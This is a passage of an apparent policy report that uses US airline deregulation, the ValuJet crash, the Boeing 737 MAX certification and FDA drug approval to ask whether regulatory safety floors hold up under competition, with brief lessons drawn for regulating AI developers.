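US airlines provide the closest real test of a safety floor that was already in force when new competitors arrived. Until 1978, a federal agency, the Civil Aeronautics Board, limited entry and suppressed price competition. The Airline Deregulation Act ended those controls but left safety regulation with another agency, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). From 1990 to 1994 alone, 79 airlines less than five years old flew scheduled services, according to *Aviation Safety* (1996), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO.

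### How the floor works for an airline

A new airline needs two federal approvals. The Transportation Department examines its managers, its finances and its willingness to obey the rules. The FAA checks its manuals, aircraft, facilities and staff before granting an operating certificate. (The FAA also certifies each aircraft design.)

Much of what follows is a process floor. An airline must follow an approved maintenance programme, with light checks every few days and deeper ones after a set number of flight hours. The code for large airlines limits crews' working hours, prescribes their training, and requires a licensed dispatcher to double-check the pilot's planning. FAA inspectors make spot checks and occasional full reviews, and the agency can suspend or revoke a certificate. A separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), investigates accidents and recommends changes,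 which the FAA may refuse.

### Accident rates before and after 1978

In *Fear of Flying?* (1991), the economist Nancy Rose reports that the accident rate per million flights was 54% lower in the ten years after deregulation than in the ten years before. A passenger's risk of dying on a domestic jet flight fell from 1 in 2.5 million in 1971–78 to 1 in 7.4 million in 1979–86. Among established airlines, the rate of accidents that began with an equipment failure fell by 71%, whereas one would expect more equipment failures if airlines had cut maintenance to save money.

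This doesn't prove that the floor protected safety, because accident rates had been falling since at least 1955 as technology improved. As a better test, Rose extended the 1955–77 trend and checked whether later accident rates were above it. The rates for 1987–90 were slightly high, but no rise above the trend was statistically significant. GAO's *Aviation Safety* (1999) described the accident rate as roughly constant over two decades, so the long decline had stalled at some point. Competition may have contributed, or the easiest improvements may already have been made.

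Even if safety after 1978 followed the earlier trend exactly, there would be two possible explanations: the floor stopped competition from eroding safety, or competition never threatened it. The FAA regulated safety both before and after 1978, so there is no comparison group of large airlines without a floor.

Deregulation brought freer pricing and entry, but it is less clear that it brought a lasting rise in the number of large airlines. Of the 35 large airlines that Rose studied, nine entered scheduled interstate service after 1978, and 11 had left the industry by 1986, mostly through mergers.

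### Were the new airlines as safe?

New and established airlines operated under the same safety code, but their records differed on several measures. The first two rows below come from studies in Rose's review, and the others come from GAO's 1996 report.

| Measure | Established airlines | New airlines |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger's risk of death per jet flight, 1979–86 | 1 in 11.8 million | 1 in 870,000 |
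| Fatal accidents per million departures, jets, 1979–85 | 0.22 | 0.90 |
| All accidents per million departures, large airlines, 1990–94 | 3.0 | 13.5 |
| All accidents per million departures, commuter airlines, 1990–94 | 4.6 | 4.8 |

The gaps are based on very few accidents. Only three of the 19 newcomers in the first row had a fatal accident, each just one. Judging by GAO's figures, the rate for new large airlines reflects about four accidents. Studies of all accidents in the early years of deregulation generally found newcomers no worse than established airlines. One study found that newcomers' accident rate was less than half that of established airlines, other things equal, and suggested that regulators may have watched newcomers more closely.

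The figures in the first row also imply that newcomers made only about 5% of the flights, so national averages could keep improving even if the newcomers were much more dangerous. For AI, this suggests that extra firms could lower average safety without any racing effect if incumbents stay as careful as before but newcomers are less experienced at meeting the same rules.

### Profits and accidents

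A floor that fully neutralized competitive pressure would also break any link between an airline's finances and its safety. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, looked for that link in data on the 35 airlines from 1957 to 1986. Accidents are rare, whole-number events, so she used a Poisson model, in which

expected accidents = departures × exp(*a* + *b* × last year's operating margin + other factors).

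The operating margin is the share of revenue left after operating costs. Rose used the previous year's margin because an accident can itself reduce profits. The other factors included average flight length, experience, the share of international flights, conditions in Alaska, and the year, which accounts for technological improvements common to all airlines.

Rose's estimate of *b* was −0.97, with a standard error of 0.54, just short of significance at the 5% level. At that estimate, a margin 7.6 percentage points higher went with about 7% fewer accidents, or 3.17 per million departures instead of 3.42. The link was stronger and more precisely estimated when she compared each airline only with itself over time. This counts against the idea that the link exists only because good managers produce both profits and safety.

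Size seemed to matter. For airlines with fewer than 75,000 departures a year, the estimates of *b* ranged from −2.0 to −2.8. If extra competition cut such an airline's margin from 5% to zero, they would imply 11% to 15% more accidents. For the six largest airlines Rose found no clear effect. The accident data could not rule out that all sizes were alike, but reports of less serious incidents from 1981 to 1986 did. There, one extra percentage point of margin went with 4% to 8% fewer reports at small airlines, 2% to 3% fewer at medium ones, and slightly more at the largest. (Airlines may differ in how honestly they report incidents.)

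Rose suggests that the FAA may have constrained the largest airlines more tightly, or that these airlines may have been able to borrow more easily in bad years. If the first explanation is right, the same code constrained some firms while leaving others room to economize. She adds that her results aren't evidence for or against deregulation, because one would first need to know how it affected profits.

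But a later study by Madsen of 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007, as described by BYU, found that airlines were safest when their finances were much better or much worse than in the recent past. Each 10% deviation from an airline's profit goal, in either direction, was associated with a 7% lower likelihood of an accident. This suggests that the risk is highest when an airline is close to its target, where a small saving on safety could determine whether it meets the target. Neither study measured the number of competitors, so they address only one step of the argument, the link from financial pressure to accidents.

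### Commuter airlines and the weaker code

Commuter airlines, by contrast, grew quickly under a weaker safety floor. Aircraft with more than 30 seats flew under Part 121 of the federal rules, while scheduled flights in smaller aircraft came under Part 135, which was less stringent in some ways (Moore 1995, *Commuter and Large Air Carriers*). After 1978, large airlines abandoned many small towns, and commuter airlines took over the routes.

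In 1979–85, 1.27 passengers died for every million who boarded a commuter flight, compared with 0.38 on the main established airlines. The safety code was only one possible reason, since commuter airlines also flew smaller aircraft, often to airports with poorer equipment. Rose notes that the commuter partners of one large airline, Allegheny, matched the jets' safety record in the 1970s, while the commuter industry as a whole did much worse. A parent company's concern for its reputation may have partly substituted for a stricter law.

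The FAA tightened its safety rules for commuter airlines in 1978, just as the market opened. The death rate among commuter passengers then fell by more than half between 1970–78 and 1979–85. This is perhaps the best evidence in the airline record that a higher floor can raise safety while competition grows. But the accident rate of established large airlines fell by about as much over the same years, so the new rules may explain only part of the drop.

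Commuter airlines' accident rates had fallen by three quarters since 1980, but NTSB (1994) still put them at twice those of domestic Part 121 airlines. The FAA's estimate for 1994, reported by Aviation Week, showed a smaller gap, with 0.35 accidents per 100,000 departures for commuters and 0.25 for Part 121 airlines.

The FAA's *Commuter Operations and General Certification and Operations Requirements* (1995) moved scheduled flights in aircraft with 10 to 30 seats to Part 121, a change known as "one level of safety". The FAA estimated that these airlines would have 67 extra accidents over 15 years if the safety gap persisted. It also noted that some manufacturers had kept increasingly sophisticated aircraft at 19 seats to qualify for lighter design rules. The FAA delayed its most expensive aircraft requirements because it expected many operators of 10- to 15-seat aircraft to switch to models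 with nine seats or fewer, which had worse accident records. AI laws that apply above a certain amount of computing power could give firms a similar incentive to stay just below that threshold.

Accident rates before and after the change can't settle whether the rule worked. The larger commuter aircraft had switched to Part 121 by 20 March 1997 (Flight Safety Foundation, 2006). The accident rate for the remaining "commuters" then jumped, but that category had just lost its larger aircraft. The Part 121 rate stayed low and roughly constant from 1994 to 2006 (Flight Safety Foundation, 2008). However, GAO's earlier figures imply that this rate would have risen by less than a fifth even if every commuter airline had moved across without improving at all, and yearly fluctuations could easily hide a rise of that size.

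### ValuJet outgrows its inspectors

ValuJet, a low-cost airline based in Atlanta, began flying in October 1993 with two aircraft and had 52 by May 1996. It sent its heavy maintenance to outside contractors. On 11 May 1996 a fire in the cargo hold of Flight 592 brought the aircraft down in the Everglades, killing everyone on board. The hold contained oxygen generators that the contractor SabreTech had removed from other ValuJet aircraft.

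According to the NTSB's *ValuJet 592 Accident Report*, the FAA had carried out 1,471 maintenance-related inspections of the airline since 1993, but none of ValuJet's successive chief maintenance inspectors had completed an inspection of SabreTech. The FAA's Atlanta office had asked for more inspectors to keep up with ValuJet, and its superiors refused because a staffing formula showed that the office had enough. The formula did not account for how fast an airline was growing.

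The inspector in charge of ValuJet's flight operations testified that he "had no right to step in and request that they be slowed", because the airline was meeting its requirements. In February 1996, a team at FAA headquarters recommended considering whether ValuJet should have to requalify for its certificate, but neither the Atlanta office nor the airline saw the team's report before the crash. Later that month, after several mishaps, the FAA did require ValuJet to seek approval for any further growth. Neither the agency nor the airline disclosed the restriction at the time, as Lopez reported.

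The safety rules also had a gap. They didn't require a fire suppression system in the cargo hold, and the hold had none (NTSB 1997). The NTSB had called for better protection against cargo fires in 1988. The FAA dropped the idea in 1993, after estimating that it would cost more than $350 million, and proposed such a rule only after the crash.

Three days after the accident, FAA head David Hinson told senators that there was "no grey area" in whether an airline was safe, FlightGlobal reported. By June he had conceded that the agency should have dealt with ValuJet's growth sooner, according to Aerossurance's *ValuJet Flight 592*. The airline stopped flying that month under an agreement with the FAA. It resumed flights in September, initially with approval for at most 15 aircraft.

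The crash shows how a safety floor can weaken without any change in the law when firms grow and subcontract faster than the assessor can monitor them. A regulator of AI developers would face the same problem if it based its staffing on the number of firms and ignored how quickly each was growing. A single crash is not enough, however, to show that low-cost competition makes flying dangerous.

### What carries over to AI

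The parts of the airline system that would transfer most easily to AI are approval before operation, repeated inspection afterwards, and the power to halt a firm. The evidence that they keep competition from eroding safety transfers less well, partly because the competition is different. If airlines cut corners, they do so because margins are thin. The race models assume that the first firm to succeed wins something like the whole industry for good, which an airline doesn't do by opening a route first.

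Aviation regulators also have far more accidents and incidents to learn from. US scheduled airlines had 201 accidents in 1990–94, 45 of them fatal, and many more minor incidents. But GAO had concluded in 1988 that accidents were too rare to reveal significant differences between similar airlines. There is no such record of AI catastrophes, so a regulator would have to judge developers by tests and near misses, which are harder to interpret for AI than for aircraft. Engineers understand metal cracking and engine wear well enough to set inspection intervals, but no comparable theory predicts when an AI model will fail.

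Passengers can also punish an airline for a fatal accident, though how strongly is uncertain. In studies Rose reviewed, an airline's share price fell by about 1.3% on the first trading day after a fatal accident. In the period after deregulation, an airline that had such an accident lost perhaps 10% to 15% of one month's traffic, most of it within two months. The FAA gave this pressure more weight. In its 1995 rule, it called the industry's knowledge that people would stop flying if accidents became common "the main reason that air transportation is safe". If the FAA was right, the safety floor contributed less to the airlines' record than comparisons with AI usually assume. Many victims of an AI disaster would not be customers of the firm responsible, so they could not punish it by taking their business away.

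Pilots also have reason to be careful because they are on board. They can escape the danger by refusing to fly a faulty aircraft, whereas an AI developer that holds back is still exposed to disasters its rivals cause.

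## The Boeing 737 MAX: a certification floor weakened by competitive pressure

The safety code for airlines depends on a separate safety floor for manufacturers, because airlines buy aircraft whose designs regulators have already approved. Boeing and Airbus build most of the world's large passenger jets, and both must meet that floor before selling a new model. Regulators approved Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2017. By March 2019, two of the aircraft had crashed, killing 346 people.

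The most detailed account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Democratic staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation. Its judgements are harsh, but it quotes many internal documents from Boeing and the FAA, so readers can check much of its reasoning against the evidence.

### How the FAA approves a design

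The FAA issues a type certificate once a manufacturer has shown that a design meets the airworthiness standards. Some of these standards are quite specific. One requires a cockpit warning to reach the pilots through at least two senses, such as sight and hearing.

A manufacturer that changes an existing design can apply for an amended certificate instead of a new one. Whatever it changes must meet current standards, but it can ask for an exception if the change doesn't affect the area in question, or if complying would add little to safety or be impractical.

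The FAA leaves most of the checking to the manufacturers. It authorizes some of their employees, then called authorized representatives, to act on its behalf. The FAA has delegated work to industry for more than 50 years, and other countries' regulators do the same. A programme created in 2005 widened the practice, on the understanding that the FAA would stay directly involved in anything new or critical to safety. By 2018 four US manufacturers were approving about 94% of the certification work on their own aircraft.

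### From a rival's new engines to two crashes

In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its A320 with new engines that were expected to improve fuel efficiency by up to 15%. James Albaugh, who ran Boeing's commercial aircraft business, told employees in January 2011 that he saw no compelling case for putting new engines on the 737. He preferred to build a new small aircraft by about the end of the decade.

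That spring American Airlines, which had bought only Boeing aircraft for more than a decade, warned Boeing that it was about to order hundreds of Airbus jets. In July it ordered 260, half of them A320neos. By then Boeing had reversed its position, and American also pledged to buy 100 existing 737s and 100 with new engines. Boeing announced the re-engined 737 in August with commitments for 496 aircraft. One industry analyst estimated that new engines would cost about $3 billion to develop, compared with $10 billion for a new aircraft.

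Boeing also wanted pilots of older 737s to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training. In December 2011 it signed a contract with Southwest Airlines that would cut the price of each MAX by at least $1 million if the FAA required such training. Southwest later had 200 firm orders and options on another 191, so the clause could have cost Boeing at least $200 million, or $391 million if Southwest exercised every option. Moody's estimated that Boeing made $12 million to $15 million on each MAX, so a $1 million discount would have cut that by roughly 7% to 8%.

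The goal of avoiding simulator training influenced the engineering. In 2013 an engineer proposed adding synthetic airspeed, which Boeing had included on its 787. This is a computed figure that can be compared with the measured airspeed. Managers refused, partly because of the cost and partly because the change might have led to simulator training.

The MAX's larger engines sat further forward and higher on the wings, which made the nose more likely to pitch up in some conditions and risk a stall. Boeing countered this with software called MCAS, which could move part of the tail to push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on a single sensor measuring the angle of the oncoming air.

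The House committee traced what Boeing knew about MCAS and what it told others:

- **November 2012:** A Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and found the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds.
- **June 2013:** Minutes of a Boeing meeting warned that presenting MCAS as a new function might bring "greater certification and training impact". Staff agreed to describe it outside the company as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing system.
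- **March 2016:** Boeing gave MCAS more power to move the tail at low speeds. Within hours it asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the officials who agreed did not know about the redesign.
- **August 2016:** The FAA provisionally approved training without a simulator. Pilots could complete it on a computer in about two hours.

On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610 triggered MCAS more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, another false reading triggered MCAS four times on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed with 157 people on board. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so.

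### An old design with exceptions

The MAX was the 12th variant of an aircraft the FAA first certified in 1967. Boeing listed 201 significant changes from the previous 737, and in 2012 the FAA ruled that together they made the MAX a significantly different product. The MAX therefore had to meet current standards, apart from any exceptions.

One exception covered the system that alerts the crew to faults. Since 1982, newly designed airliners have commonly had a central display that ranks warnings by urgency. In a June 2012 presentation, Boeing employees acknowledged that the 737's alerts would not meet the latest rule and warned of "considerable program cost and schedule risk" if the company had to comply. They proposed arguing that compliance was impractical and asked the finance staff to help structure a "cost story". The FAA accepted the argument.

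The certification floor failed partly because a dangerous aircraft could meet it. The FAA commissioned an international review by experts from the FAA, NASA and other countries' aviation authorities. According to the House committee, the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the process for changed aircraft, but that the process did not adequately address the combined effect of many changes or how pilots cope with them. After the Lion Air crash, a draft FAA review of MCAS also found no breach of the rules.

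Competition clearly played a role. Boeing had been considering a new aircraft, which would have had to meet all current standards, but dropped the idea when it was about to lose a major customer. But the rule that allowed exceptions dates from 2000, a decade before the A320neo.

It is less clear how much the choice of certificate mattered. A panel appointed by the US Transportation Secretary asked a range of experts whether a new type certificate would have produced a safer aircraft, and reported that all said no. A Boeing engineer who had worked on the MAX told senators this was "utterly incorrect". The panel's view is hard to reconcile with the exception for crew alerts, because a new design would have needed a modern alerting system. It is uncertain whether such a system would have saved either flight, but some experts thought it might have reduced the pilots' confusion.

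### Checks by Boeing's own employees

In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks on the MAX to Boeing, about a third. By November 2016, it had delegated 79 of 91, or 87%. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing's roughly 1,500 authorized representatives had about 45 staff, including 24 engineers, some of whom were also doing certification work.

In 2015, an authorized representative asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In 2016, one raised concerns about faulty sensor readings and repeated MCAS activation, both of which contributed to the crashes. Colleagues discounted the concerns, and the House committee found that the FAA never heard about them. At least four representatives knew about the 10-second test and did not report it. Representatives often had no duty to report such things.

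In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who responded said they had perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019) describes similar findings from the international review panel, which also concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's plans for certifying it.

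Rivalry with Airbus did not create this system. The FAA delegated work because it had limited staff and aircraft were becoming more complex, and the 2005 programme came before the A320neo. Schedule pressure may have encouraged the FAA to hand over more tasks as the MAX progressed, but the figures don't show why it did so. Delegation mattered mainly because it put the people doing the checks under the same commercial pressure as everyone else at Boeing. (Private assessors paid by the firms they check have a similar conflict.)

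### Information that did not reach the FAA

Boeing denies hiding MCAS. It told the House committee that its employees had repeatedly disclosed the system by name to the FAA, foreign regulators and customers, and had called it new. The international reviewers agreed that the FAA had some knowledge of MCAS, but found that the information had reached separate groups in fragments, so nobody could easily see what the system did. They believed that if FAA specialists had fully understood MCAS, they would probably have opened a formal inquiry and found that the system could overpower the pilots' controls.

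The effect of competition is clearest in this part of the case because Boeing's records show its motive. The 2013 meeting was about avoiding costs, certification work and training, and under its promise to Southwest, Boeing would lose money if it failed to avoid the training. Southwest could ask for such a promise partly because it could have bought from Airbus.

The penalties for misleading the FAA were small by comparison. At the end of 2015, Boeing settled 13 FAA enforcement investigations, most of them about its failure to correct known problems or report them promptly. It paid $12 million and risked another $24 million if it broke the terms. The Southwest clause put more than five times as much at stake on firm orders alone.

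Boeing also withheld information when it had less obvious competitive reasons to do so, which looks more like a general habit of concealment than a response to Airbus. In August 2017 it found that an alert in the certified design, meant to warn pilots when the two sensors disagreed, did not work on most MAX aircraft. Boeing planned to fix the alert in 2020, alongside the launch of a later model, and did not tell the FAA or the airlines about the problem until after the Lion Air crash.

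### Pressure on the regulator

FAA managers sometimes overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour. The House committee identified one case involving the MAX's rudder cables and another involving lightning protection on the 787. In a 2020 survey, 56% of staff in the FAA's certification service said outside influence on the agency was excessive and was affecting safety, although the crashes may have affected their answers.

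The FAA was also slow to act after the first crash. In December 2018 it estimated that, without a fix to MCAS, the MAX fleet could have 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, killing more than 2,900 people. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

The House committee calls this regulatory capture, meaning the regulator had come to serve the company it was supposed to oversee. Rivalry with Airbus gave Boeing a reason to pressure the FAA, but the evidence doesn't establish that FAA managers gave in because of that rivalry. Boeing was the only US maker of large passenger jets, and a regulator may find it harder to be strict with a sole national producer than with one of several. If so, having fewer firms could weaken a safety floor. A regulator overseeing three AI developers might need more protection from their influence than one overseeing eight, even though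 it would need fewer inspectors.

### Bad management or a weak regulator

Many current and former employees blame Boeing's management more than its rival. They told the House committee that Boeing gradually put cost and schedule ahead of engineering after it merged with McDonnell Douglas in 1997. Harry Stonecipher, who came from McDonnell Douglas and became Boeing's president, said in 2004 that he had meant to change the culture so that Boeing ran "like a business rather than a great engineering firm".

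Boeing's finances support this view. Between 2013 and 2019 the company spent $43.1 billion on share buybacks and $17.4 billion on dividends, about six times the estimated cost of a new aircraft. It could have afforded more testing and still competed with Airbus.

The 787 had similar problems before the MAX flew. Regulators grounded it worldwide in 2013 after two battery failures. The NTSB found that Boeing had not considered the worst effects of a battery fire and that the FAA had missed the omission. Competition with the A320neo cannot explain the 787's faults, because the 787 was a new design and not a hurried response to that plane.

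Airbus faced equally close competition from Boeing and also put new engines on an old design, but no similar pair of crashes followed. Close competition alone was therefore not enough to cause the 737 MAX disaster.

These explanations are compatible. Competition gave Boeing a reason to hurry and to avoid simulator training, its managers chose to play down MCAS, and the FAA failed to catch them. A better-run company might have resisted the pressure, and a stronger regulator might have blocked the aircraft's approval. Since a law cannot guarantee good managers, a safety floor has to work even when a company is badly run and under pressure.

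### Two competitors were enough

Boeing changed its plans after Airbus gained a more attractive product in 2010 and 2011 and one of Boeing's most loyal customers became ready to switch. No new manufacturer had entered the market, and the 1997 merger had reduced the number of main makers of large jets from three to two.

This fits the Armstrong race with public information, in which the danger depends on the leader's margin over the runner-up. Keeping the number of AI developers at three would not prevent a similar failure if two of them were closely matched.

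The number of manufacturers could still matter. With three or four, Southwest might have negotiated an even larger penalty, or an airline worried about safety might have had more alternatives. Competition between aircraft makers also differs from a race with one winner, since Boeing and Airbus both expect to keep selling aircraft for decades.

### What changed after the crashes

Boeing redesigned MCAS to use both sensors and to stop activating repeatedly, and in January 2020 it recommended simulator training after all. The FAA cleared the MAX to fly again in November 2020. A month later Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which addressed most of the weaknesses:

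- Manufacturers must give the FAA safety-critical information about their designs, including about systems that can act without a pilot's command.
- The FAA must approve the individual employees who check designs on its behalf, and it can fine a company whose managers interfere with them.
- The FAA must review a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates certain critical safety findings.
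- The FAA must revise its process for approving changes to existing aircraft.

The Act, passed after 346 people had died in MAX crashes, also barred the FAA from certifying airliners without modern crew alerts after December 2022. Boeing had not finished certifying two more versions of the MAX by then, and Congress lifted the deadline for them before the requirement had affected any MAX. In return, Boeing had to add other safety features across the MAX fleet. Supporters of the change argued that pilots would be safer with the same alerts on every MAX. That argument is reasonable, but Boeing had also argued from commonality when it sought its original exception.

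In January 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew out of a nearly new MAX on an Alaska Airlines flight. Nobody died. The NTSB found that factory workers had removed the panel for a repair and not reinstalled its four bolts. It blamed Boeing's training and oversight of workers, and also criticized the FAA. The 2020 Act had focused on how the FAA approves designs, but here Boeing had failed to build an approved design correctly.

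The blowout also affected the criminal case against Boeing. In January 2021 the Justice Department had charged the company with conspiring to defraud the United States, alleging that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. The department agreed to drop the charge if Boeing paid $2.5 billion and kept to certain terms for three years. Most of that money was compensation for airlines and the crash victims' families, and $243.6 million was a criminal fine. A jury acquitted one of the pilots, Mark Forkner, in 2022.

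The panel blew out two days before the three-year agreement ended. In May 2024 prosecutors said Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to run an adequate compliance programme. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the plea deal that December. The Justice Department then agreed not to prosecute in return for about $1.1 billion in payments and investments, and the judge dismissed the case in November 2025.

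The criminal fine was not much larger than the $200 million Boeing stood to lose on Southwest's firm orders. A fine of that size deters a company only if the company is almost certain to be caught. The crashes cost Boeing far more, nearly $19 billion by January 2020, but the prospect of such a loss deters only managers who expect a crash.

After the blowout, the FAA also limited how fast Boeing could grow, which it had been reluctant to do with ValuJet. It capped MAX production at 38 aircraft a month, which reduced the reward for rushing. It raised the cap to 42 in October 2025 and approved 47 in May 2026, the latter according to *Boeing focused on production, not new orders at Farnborough Airshow* (Catchpole and Shepardson, 2026). Boeing has since struggled to keep up that pace because wing production lagged (Airways, *Wing Output Slows Boeing's Bid to Stabilize 737 MAX at 47 a Month*).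 It is aiming for 52 a month in 2027 (CAPA, *Boeing targeting ramp up to 52 737 MAXs per month in 2027*).

The FAA has also begun to return some delegated work to Boeing. In 2019 it stopped Boeing from issuing the final safety certificate for each finished MAX, and in 2022 it did the same for the 787. In September 2025 it let Boeing resume issuing certificates for some aircraft, alternating weeks with FAA inspectors. The FAA still controls the next increase in capacity. *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026) reported in November that Boeing's new 737 assembly line must pass an FAA audit before it can deliver aircraft.

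## Drug approval: a test before sale among racing firms

Drug companies, like Boeing, test their own products, but government scientists review the results before a company may sell a drug. Several companies often develop similar molecules to treat the same disease, and reaching the market first can be worth a great deal. This makes drug approval the clearest example of a safety floor that applies equally to companies racing each other.

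### From the laboratory to the pharmacy

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines companies may sell. A new drug goes through six steps:

1. The company tests it in the laboratory and on animals, then sends the FDA its results and a plan for human trials.
2. In phase 1, typically 20 to 100 volunteers take the drug so that researchers can find a safe dose.
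3. In phase 2, up to several hundred patients take it, to see whether it seems to work.
4. In phase 3, researchers usually assign hundreds or thousands of patients at random to the drug or to a comparison treatment.
5. FDA staff check that the application is complete, review the data, and approve or refuse the drug.
6. After approval, the company reports side effects, and the FDA can demand warnings, more studies or withdrawal.

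The sequence of tests is a process floor, but the FDA's final decision depends on the results. The agency weighs harm against benefit, so it may accept side effects in a cancer drug that it would not accept in a headache pill. Few candidates win approval. In *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas cite a survey of 15 large companies, which found that 7.1% of the drugs they proposed to test on people between 1963 and 1967 had been approved by April 1974.

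In 1938, Congress first required companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. The FDA had 60 days to object, and if it did nothing, the company could start selling. Congress tightened the law in 1962, after thalidomide, a sedative, had caused severe birth defects. Companies now had to prove that a drug was both safe and effective. They also had to file a plan before testing it on people, and the FDA gained control over advertising claims.

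The 1962 amendments also ended automatic approval. Before then, an overworked regulator let drugs through by default. Afterwards, an overworked regulator held them back.

### Why the leader cannot skip the test

In Han and colleagues' short race, a fine did not deter unsafe developers because the winner kept the prize. Drug approval withholds the prize, because a company that finishes first with an untested drug cannot legally sell it.

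A made-up example shows how this affects the incentive to hurry. Suppose the first drug on the market is worth 100 and a later one 60. A carefully tested drug has an 80% chance of approval, and a rushed one 40%. Rushing to be first is then worth 40 on average, and testing carefully and coming later is worth 48. If reviewers couldn't tell the two drugs apart and approved both 80% of the time, rushing would be worth 80.

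With many rivals, a late drug may be worth only 20. Care is then worth 16, so companies rush again. But as long as reviewers catch the bad drugs, the extra haste increases the number of refusals, not the number of dangerous drugs on sale. The floor can protect patients from the racing effect even when it doesn't make companies careful.

That argument rests more on how the rule works than on data. None of the studies discussed below compares the safety of drugs with few rivals to that of drugs with many.

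### Where companies still compete

With the FDA's agreement, companies choose much of a trial's design, including the endpoint, which is the outcome the trial measures. A company in a hurry prefers an endpoint that shows up quickly, such as a change in a blood test, to one that takes years, such as survival.

A larger trial can also rule out rarer side effects. If *n* patients take a drug and none has a particular side effect, the highest true rate *p* still plausible at 95% confidence satisfies (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. A trial in which none of 3,000 patients has the side effect therefore rules out a rate above about 1 in 1,000, while with 1,500 patients the limit is about 1 in 500. If a million people later take the drug, the smaller trial could have missed a side effect that harms about 2,000 of them.

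Drug makers keep competing after approval, as they did with Vioxx and Celebrex, two painkillers meant to be gentler on the stomach than older ones. The FDA approved Celebrex in December 1998 and Merck's Vioxx five months later. Each maker then ran a large trial to show that its drug caused fewer ulcers. The published report on Celebrex covered only the first six months of its trial, when the drug looked better. The advantage largely disappeared over the full trial.

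In Merck's trial of about 8,000 patients, the Vioxx group had fewer serious stomach problems than the comparison group but more heart attacks, 20 against four. The published article reported 17 of the 20, and Merck argued that the comparison drug had protected the heart. Merck meanwhile advertised Vioxx heavily to the public. It withdrew the drug in September 2004, after another trial found that patients on Vioxx had about twice as many heart attacks, strokes and similar events as those on a placebo.

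A company with no rival would also have had reason to play down those heart attacks, so the case can't show how much the race contributed. It does show that a test before sale does much less to constrain what a company claims later. Rules on those claims seem to matter. According to an article from the Cato Institute, manufacturers generally gave less information about hazards in Latin America than in the United States, where they had to meet FDA standards.

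### Deadlines for the regulator

Companies can also press the regulator to go faster. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees to pay for more reviewers, and the agency accepted target dates in return. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. By 2008 the agency was promising to decide on 90% of new drugs within ten months, or six months for priority drugs.

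In 2008, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn used these dates to test whether time pressure affects safety. They checked whether drugs that the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline had more problems later than drugs it approved at other times. In their original analysis, the odds of a later safety withdrawal were 5.5 times as high for the near-deadline group, but the estimate was very imprecise (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 27.8).

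The FDA replied that the data contained mistakes. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reported that Carpenter acknowledged them but said the agency's records had errors too. In the corrected figures, 15% of 88 near-deadline drugs had severe safety problems, compared with 5% of the others. That is about 13 drugs, compared with four at a 5% rate, so reclassifying a handful could change the result.

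Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues published a larger analysis in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012). They found that approvals pile up just before deadlines, and again linked time pressure to later safety problems. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli responded in *Time Enough for Safety* that the data still contained clear errors and left out obvious confounding factors. After they corrected for both, the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. All three were FDA economists, so they had a stake in the answer, though their corrections could still be right.

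The evidence that decisions bunch just before the deadline is therefore stronger than the evidence that this causes harm. Drugs approved just before the deadline might have worse records because doubtful drugs take longer to review. But if that were the full explanation, drugs approved after the deadline should have the worst records, and in the 2008 study they did better than those approved just before it.

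When more firms enter, each extra application brings in fees that pay for reviewers, whereas the FAA office that oversaw ValuJet had no such link between its workload and its staffing.

### Approval on early evidence

Since 1992 the FDA has also been able to grant accelerated approval to drugs for serious diseases. The company shows an effect on a surrogate endpoint, such as a shrinking tumour, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. It must confirm the benefit in a later trial while selling the drug.

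Combining fast-track schemes can save years. In *FDA Facilitated Regulatory Pathways*, the median time from the start of human trials to approval was 1,624 days for drugs that combined accelerated approval with two other fast-track schemes, compared with 2,513 days for drugs that used none. But the median for all drugs that used at least one scheme was 2,620 days, slightly longer than for drugs that used none, so using a scheme does not by itself make development fast.

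The weak point of accelerated approval is the promised confirming trial, because a company already selling its drug has little reason to hurry. EMD Serono won accelerated approval for a fertility drug, lutropin alfa, but later said the trial it had agreed to was not feasible, and the drug's approval ended in 2016. Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, won accelerated approval in 2011 and failed its confirming trial in 2019, but the FDA did not remove it until 2023. Congress now lets the FDA require that the confirming trial be under way before approval.

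### The vouchers of 2025

Companies pay for faster review. Under an older scheme, a company that develops a drug for certain neglected diseases earns a voucher for faster review of another drug, and may sell the voucher. *Priorities for the Priority Review Voucher* (Ridley, 2017) reports an average price of $200 million for about four months saved, or roughly $50 million a month.

In June 2025 the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, announced vouchers for much faster review of drugs that serve "national priorities", including lower prices and domestic manufacturing. According to the FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program*, a review should take one to two months instead of six or more, with the same standard for approval. Companies cannot sell the vouchers.

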